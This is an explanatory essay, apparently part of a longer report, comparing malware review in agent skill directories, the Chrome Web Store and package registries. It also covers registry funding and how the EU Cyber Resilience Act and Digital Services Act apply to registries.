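
### Does the malware scan depend on the plan?

In November 2026, Novaknown reported that Anthropic checks Claude's add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this for skills and plugins that a customer's employees upload themselves. Scanning of these uploads is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

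Novaknown's claim is too broad because Anthropic also scans every version of each plugin in its public directory, and its rules for that scan don't mention the user's plan. A ten-person company that installs a plugin from the directory therefore gets one that has passed a scan. If an employee uploads a skill from somewhere else, nobody at Anthropic checks it.

The Enterprise scan doesn't cover MCP servers or skills that the organisation already had. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, it also leaves out skills uploaded through the Claude API, the service that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The scan isn't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys or use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, so some of the customers with the most sensitive data can't use it.

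Novaknown puts the Enterprise minimum at 20 seats, so the ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many as it needs. Scanning costs can't explain much of that. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a SkillSpector scan cost about 16 cents, so scanning 50 uploads a month at that price would cost $8. Anthropic's scanner may cost more to run, and false alarms would bring requests for help. Still, small companies are the least likely to employ someone who can read a skill's code. PyPI's quarantine, by comparison, protects everyone who installs from PyPI, whether or not they have given it money.

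### The Chrome Web Store's record

Company directories for agents are too new to show how well this kind of review works over many years. Google's Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser add-ons called extensions, has been open since 2011. Google vets extensions before publication, and many users trust an extension simply because it is in the official store, as *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) notes.

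Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied the store's record from July 2020 to May 2023. They used ChromeStats, an outside service that copies the store's listings daily and keeps those Google later deletes. This gave them 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 15,404 removed for breaking other rules. They added 184 extensions in which an earlier study had found security flaws, and compared all of these with 226,762 extensions with no known problem.

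Google removed the malicious extensions an average of 380 days after their last update. One of them, TeleApp, had gone 8.5 years without an update when Google found malware in it. Hsu and colleagues treat these times as minimums, since an extension could have been malicious before its last update. The times could also overstate how long an extension was malicious, because older extensions could turn malicious without an update by loading code from outside the store.

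The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total. Adding the other two groups brings the figure to about 346 million, though this counts a person once for each extension they had. User ratings were little help in spotting malicious extensions, since about half had no ratings and the rest scored almost as well as harmless ones.

Google also missed some easy clues. It had removed 1,041 extensions by one publisher, newtabexperience.com, for malware, yet 434 others from the same publisher were still in the store in May 2023. ClawHub, by contrast, removed hightower6eu's whole account within about a week of the first known attack. Nine screenshot extensions in Google's store had an identical background script, and Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, on three different dates over two months. Hsu and colleagues concluded that Google's reviewers weren't comparing extensions'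 code.

*Risk of installing dodgy extensions from Chrome store way worse* (Vumetric, 2024) reports that just before the study came out in June 2024, Google's security team had stated that less than 1% of installs from the store that year included malware. The study's findings and Google's figure could both be right, since 1% of a billion installs a year, for example, would still be ten million malicious installs.

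### What Google has changed since

Most of Google's recent changes concern publishers, some of whom had long complained of unexplained decisions. In *Are Chrome Web Store rules not applied equally to all extensions?*, a developer reported that Google had called an extension malware without saying what was wrong with it. Since April 2026, publishers have been able to appeal from their dashboard. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store* (2026), they previously had to fill in separate forms and wait for emails without knowing the status of their case.

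In August, Bay (2026) reported in *Chrome Web Store updates* that a sharp rise in submissions had also lengthened Google's review times, and announced faster reviews and new limits on publishing. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, a review usually takes a few days but can take a few weeks. Google also reviews existing extensions from time to time.

Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* sets out new rules that require publishers to tell users if they change how they handle data. The rules also ban extensions designed to get around the safeguards or usage limits of AI services. Android Authority reported that enforcement would begin on 1 August 2026. The ban may well prevent harm, but it also benefits Google, which sells AI services.

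None of this shows whether Google now removes malware sooner. In 2025, researchers found 16 malicious extensions that attackers had bought or hijacked. The extensions had reached at least 3.2 million users before Google removed them, according to Intego.

### How far the comparison goes

Researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, but this doesn't show that company directories are safer, because ClawHub is larger and more closely studied. In an invented example, one listing in 1,000 is malicious in both an open registry of 60,000 skills and a company directory of 1,000. If outside researchers find 80% of the registry's 60 malicious listings but have only a 20% chance of finding the one in the directory, they will report 48 in the registry and most likely none in the directory, although a listing picked at random is equally risky in either. Anyone can read ClawHub's skills,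 whereas only the developer can see the code behind a remote connector.

The Chrome study supports only the narrower point that a rich company can review every submission before publication and still leave malware up for a year. It can't show that volunteers would have done better with a store of 124,000 extensions. Its 380 days also can't be compared with PyPI's response times of a few hours, because PyPI measures from when someone reports a package, while Hsu and colleagues measured from the last update.

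Anthropic and OpenAI could make a fair comparison possible by publishing how long each malicious listing was available before they removed it and how many people had installed it. They could do this without giving up control, and Vercel already makes its auditors' results public. Hsu and colleagues could study Google's store only because an outside service had kept copies of what Google deleted.

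## Who pays for public registries, and what European law asks of them

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, most public registries sell no subscriptions. They don't charge for downloads and depend on donations. In May 2026 a group of registry operators announced the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, under the Linux Foundation, to find steadier income. The OpenJS Foundation, a founding member that supports JavaScript projects, lists three other aims: shared defence against attacks, common policies, and public education about what registries need.

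In *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), published by the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), registry operators say they expect public registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that downloads grow by 30 to 50% a year while funding stays flat, and that the teams behind registries often have two or three people.

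### What donated bandwidth does not cover

Cloud companies give registries credits for storage, computing and bandwidth. Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* points out that these credits keep a registry online but don't fully fund security engineers. Registries also need people to recover lost accounts, settle disputes over names, investigate malware and answer legal requests.

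Packagist, the main registry for PHP software, says that staff are its largest cost. Staff members help publishers who have lost their login devices, mediate between companies that claim the same package name, and remove malicious releases in the middle of the night. Running the registry and its client program, Composer, will cost over $1 million in 2026.

Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft, has given open-source projects more than $20 million since 2022 and has an annual budget of over $7 million. That budget would not cover a dozen registries with Packagist's costs, and Alpha-Omega supports many other projects too.

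### Maven Central's heaviest users

Maven Central, the main Java registry, comes closest to Hardin's pasture. Each download uses bandwidth that Sonatype, which runs the registry, has to provide. Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* reports that 1% of IP addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. Many of those addresses belonged to some of the world's largest companies, whose automated systems kept downloading the same files, even though files on Maven Central never change and a company could easily store its own copies.

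If the heaviest 1% cut their downloads by 90%, total traffic would fall by about 75%. Storing copies would also speed up these companies' software builds, but an engineer has to set it up, and the repeated downloads cost them little while Sonatype paid for them.

Sonatype first slowed downloads from individual IP addresses. This missed organisations that spread their traffic over hundreds or thousands of addresses, often without meaning to get around the limit. Sonatype's *Beyond IPs* describes organisations that downloaded the same components more than half a million times a month. Sonatype then began to count each organisation's traffic as a whole. Penalising an address has little effect because an address, like a $2 account, is easy to replace.

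Under Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, first blocks are short, which gives an organisation time to find the cause, but repeated overuse can bring a block of up to 30 days. Sonatype can respond more harshly if traffic shifts between addresses to avoid the limits. Short first blocks suit these users because a company that builds Java software wants to keep using Maven Central. Even so, Sonatype found that many organisations ignored them until longer blocks disrupted their work.

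The limits can also affect a small user who shares a network with a heavy one. Sonatype has a commercial interest in the remedy, since it sells Nexus Repository, a program for storing copies of packages.

### Limits on publishing

Sonatype has since introduced limits for publishers. *Maven Central Publishing Limits* reports that 10% of namespaces published more than 88% of the files over 90 days. Sonatype set the free limits roughly where that top tenth begins, at about 1,000 files, 80 MB and seven releases a month. A publisher who exceeds them has 30 days before Sonatype refuses further releases, and community projects can ask for higher limits. Since 1 October 2026, a separate rule has required anyone who publishes software that supports a commercial product or service to buy a subscription, however little they publish.

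Some publishers objected. A Kotlin developer told Sonatype's co-founder, Brian Fox, in a chat that they made only two releases a year and could not fit even one within the limits. In *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026), Sonatype postponed the limits to October and conceded that file counts can reflect how a project is built rather than its commercial value. Publishers thus had some influence but no power to decide, because Sonatype's *Producer Terms* (2026) give the company sole authority to judge what is commercial and allow it to change the terms without notice.

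Codename One (2026), a small company that makes tools for building mobile apps in Java, was publishing about 26 times the storage guideline. It found it had been republishing the same libraries every week, and cut each release from 229.5 MB to 76.9 MB. That still exceeded the guidelines, so on 28 August it moved new releases to its own repository. Developers who want them must add that repository to their project settings. Codename One guarantees only six months of old versions there, but everything it had already published remains on Maven Central.

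The limits reduced waste but also drove a publisher away. Sonatype had worried about this, because Java programmers benefit from finding everything in one trusted place. Each publisher who leaves gives programmers another operator to trust and attackers another server to target.

### Who pays and who might be shut out

| Source of money | Example | Who pays | Who might lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
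| Donations | Packagist's sponsors | Companies that choose to | Registries that sponsors overlook |
| Publisher fees | Maven Central | Companies that publish commercial software, and very heavy publishers | Small companies, who may leave |
| Paid service for heavy users | Open VSX | Companies that build products on the registry | Few people, if the free service remains good |
| Public money | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds two PHP projects | Taxpayers | Registries that don't fit the agency's priorities |

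Open VSX is the closest parallel to a skill registry. The Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit, runs it for code editors that accept the same extensions as Microsoft's VS Code. In an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), the foundation's director, Mike Milinkovich, said Open VSX took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month. New AI coding tools then pushed that figure to 600 million in less than two years. For most of that time, the registry's team handled security by waiting for someone to report something odd. The team grew from one person to eight in a year, and Milinkovich said the real cost was security, more than bandwidth.

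An outage in July 2025 prompted the change. Companies whose products had stopped working called the Eclipse Foundation, many for the first time. In April 2026 the foundation began selling a managed service that promises 99.95% uptime and gives customers credits if it falls short (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*). That allows a little over four hours of outages a year. The first customers were Amazon Web Services, Google and the coding tool Cursor.

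Paying and free users share the same servers, so the money benefits both. The foundation is mainly approaching companies that send more than three requests a second, or 10,800 an hour, and it lets open-source projects exceed that limit for free. Thabang Mashologu, the foundation's marketing chief, says it has heard no complaints from the community, but he has an interest in promoting the paid service. The launch announcement lists the customers but not what they pay.

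Packagist introduced sponsorships in July, at €2,500 to €8,000 a month. Nine outside companies had signed up at launch. If each paid the lowest rate, they would contribute €270,000 a year, far less than the registry's costs. Packagist's own commercial product still covers more than half of those costs. Packagist sees sponsorship as a first step towards subscriptions that every large beneficiary would pay.

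In September, members of OpenSSF's governing board promised to take part in new funding models as customers. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among the signatories. The pledge itself provides no funding, and several of these companies run registries themselves.

Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, argues that every way of funding registries has a weakness. Companies can avoid bandwidth charges by storing copies, and they can share a subscription. Charging publishers can push them towards less secure registries, and Codename One's departure shows that this is at least possible. Advertising may damage trust.

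None of these remedies necessarily pays the people who write the software. In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Seldo (2026) proposes that registries charge companies and pass part of the money to maintainers. That might have given Dominic Tarr a reason to keep maintaining event-stream. It would also reward people for publishing junk and inflating its download counts, which people already did on skills.sh without being paid.

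Large payers may also expect influence in return, as some people suspected Ruby Central's sponsors did. A registry would be safer with many customers paying moderate sums than with one whose departure could force it to close.

### What a skill registry could copy

Skills are mostly small files, so a skill registry would probably spend more on review than on bandwidth. At ClawHub's growth rate last spring, reading each new skill once would take about ten full-time reviewers. If each reviewer cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $1 million, or about $8 for each of the roughly 127,000 skills ClawHub would gain in a year at that rate. If 20 companies that build agents split the total equally, each would pay $50,000. Reviewing updates would cost extra.

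A fee of $8 per skill would have made hightower6eu pay more than $2,800 for its 354 malicious skills. But it would barely deter a thief who needs only one skill, and like other barriers to entry, it would put off some honest newcomers. Publishers could also easily move to GitHub, which hosts skills for free.

Charging the companies whose agents install skills looks better, since it leaves publishing free. But their fees shouldn't depend only on how many requests they make. A customer could cut its requests by 90% by storing copies, but the reviewers would still have just as many skills to read. A flat annual fee would avoid this problem. It is unclear whether enough companies depend on any one skill registry to pay such a fee. Open VSX started charging only after large companies had built products on it.

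### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. It places most duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on open-source software stewards. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps those products viable. Volunteers with no legal entity can't be stewards.

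Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities when they ask. If it helps develop a product, it must also report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The same deadline applies to severe incidents on the systems it provides for development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

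Under the dates adopted in 2024, manufacturers had to start reporting on 11 September 2026. Most of the Act, including Article 24, applies from 11 December 2027.

Hosting a package is different from supporting its development. According to recital 20 in the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't count as making it available on the market. The host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. The Python Software Foundation is therefore probably a steward for the Python language but only a host for most projects on PyPI. Similarly, the OpenClaw Foundation could be a steward for its agent and only a host for the skills on ClawHub.

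New sources of income could make this distinction less clear. A distributor has to check that each product carries the required marking and documents, and must not supply one that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. A registry with 60,000 free skills could hardly do that. The Eclipse Foundation can argue that it charges for reliable service and not for the extensions, but this argument is untested because the distributors' duties have not yet taken effect. The argument would be weaker for a directory that helps its owner sell AI subscriptions.

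It is also unclear whether every skill is software. The Act defines software as computer code, and some skills contain only prose. A court might decide that instructions for a language model aren't code.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs how online services deal with illegal content and the people who post it. It covers services offered in the EU even if their operators are based elsewhere. A public registry stores publishers' files and makes them available to the public, so it appears to fit the Act's definition of an online platform. Malware built to steal passwords would normally be illegal content. An accidental security flaw would not normally make a skill illegal content, but an operator can remove the skill under the registry's own rules.

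| Duty | What it means for a registry | Does it apply to small operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | The terms explain how staff and automated tools moderate listings | Yes |
| Notices | Anyone can report illegal content electronically, and the operator tells them its decision | Yes |
| Reasons | A publisher learns why the operator restricted a listing, whether automation played a part, and how to object | Yes |
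| Complaints | A publisher has at least six months to object for free, and automated tools can't decide alone | No |
| Outside settlement | A publisher can take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision isn't binding | No |
| Repeat offenders | After a warning, the operator suspends publishers who frequently post clearly illegal content | No |

A small operator has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Many nonprofit registries would probably qualify. npm would not, because the test takes account of its owner, Microsoft.

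Some registries may have to change their procedures. PyPI's reporting button and ClawHub's reports both require an account, but the Act lets anyone send a notice, so the operators need to add a route that doesn't require one. Publishers whose listings Google or OpenAI restricted should get more than a bare label such as "malware". Operators must be as specific as reasonably possible, which probably still allows Anthropic's approach of naming only the type of problem. It is less certain whether the duty to give reasons also covers listings that an operator refused before publication.

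Much of this supports the kind of governance that Ostrom described. Operators can enforce rules that they or their communities have written, and EU countries can't require them to monitor everything they host. The duty to warn repeat offenders before suspending them resembles her graduated sanctions, and an operator can still remove malware at once. Outside settlement would also give npm's publishers an independent hearing, which they don't get from GitHub. But the Act doesn't give publishers on small registries a right to such a hearing, and it doesn't give any publishers or users a vote on the rules.

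The paperwork is harder for small teams. If PyPI spent ten minutes answering each of the roughly 2,000 malware reports it received in 2025, the work would take about 333 hours, or two months for its one full-time safety employee. Standard replies would reduce that time a lot. The Act also requires any operator based outside the EU, however small, to appoint a legal representative there.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a volunteer-run skill registry. The Act applies to services that operators normally provide for payment, though the money need not come from the user. A registry that neither charges nor advertises could argue that it is outside the Act, but that argument becomes harder to make once the registry sells a service to fund its reviewers.
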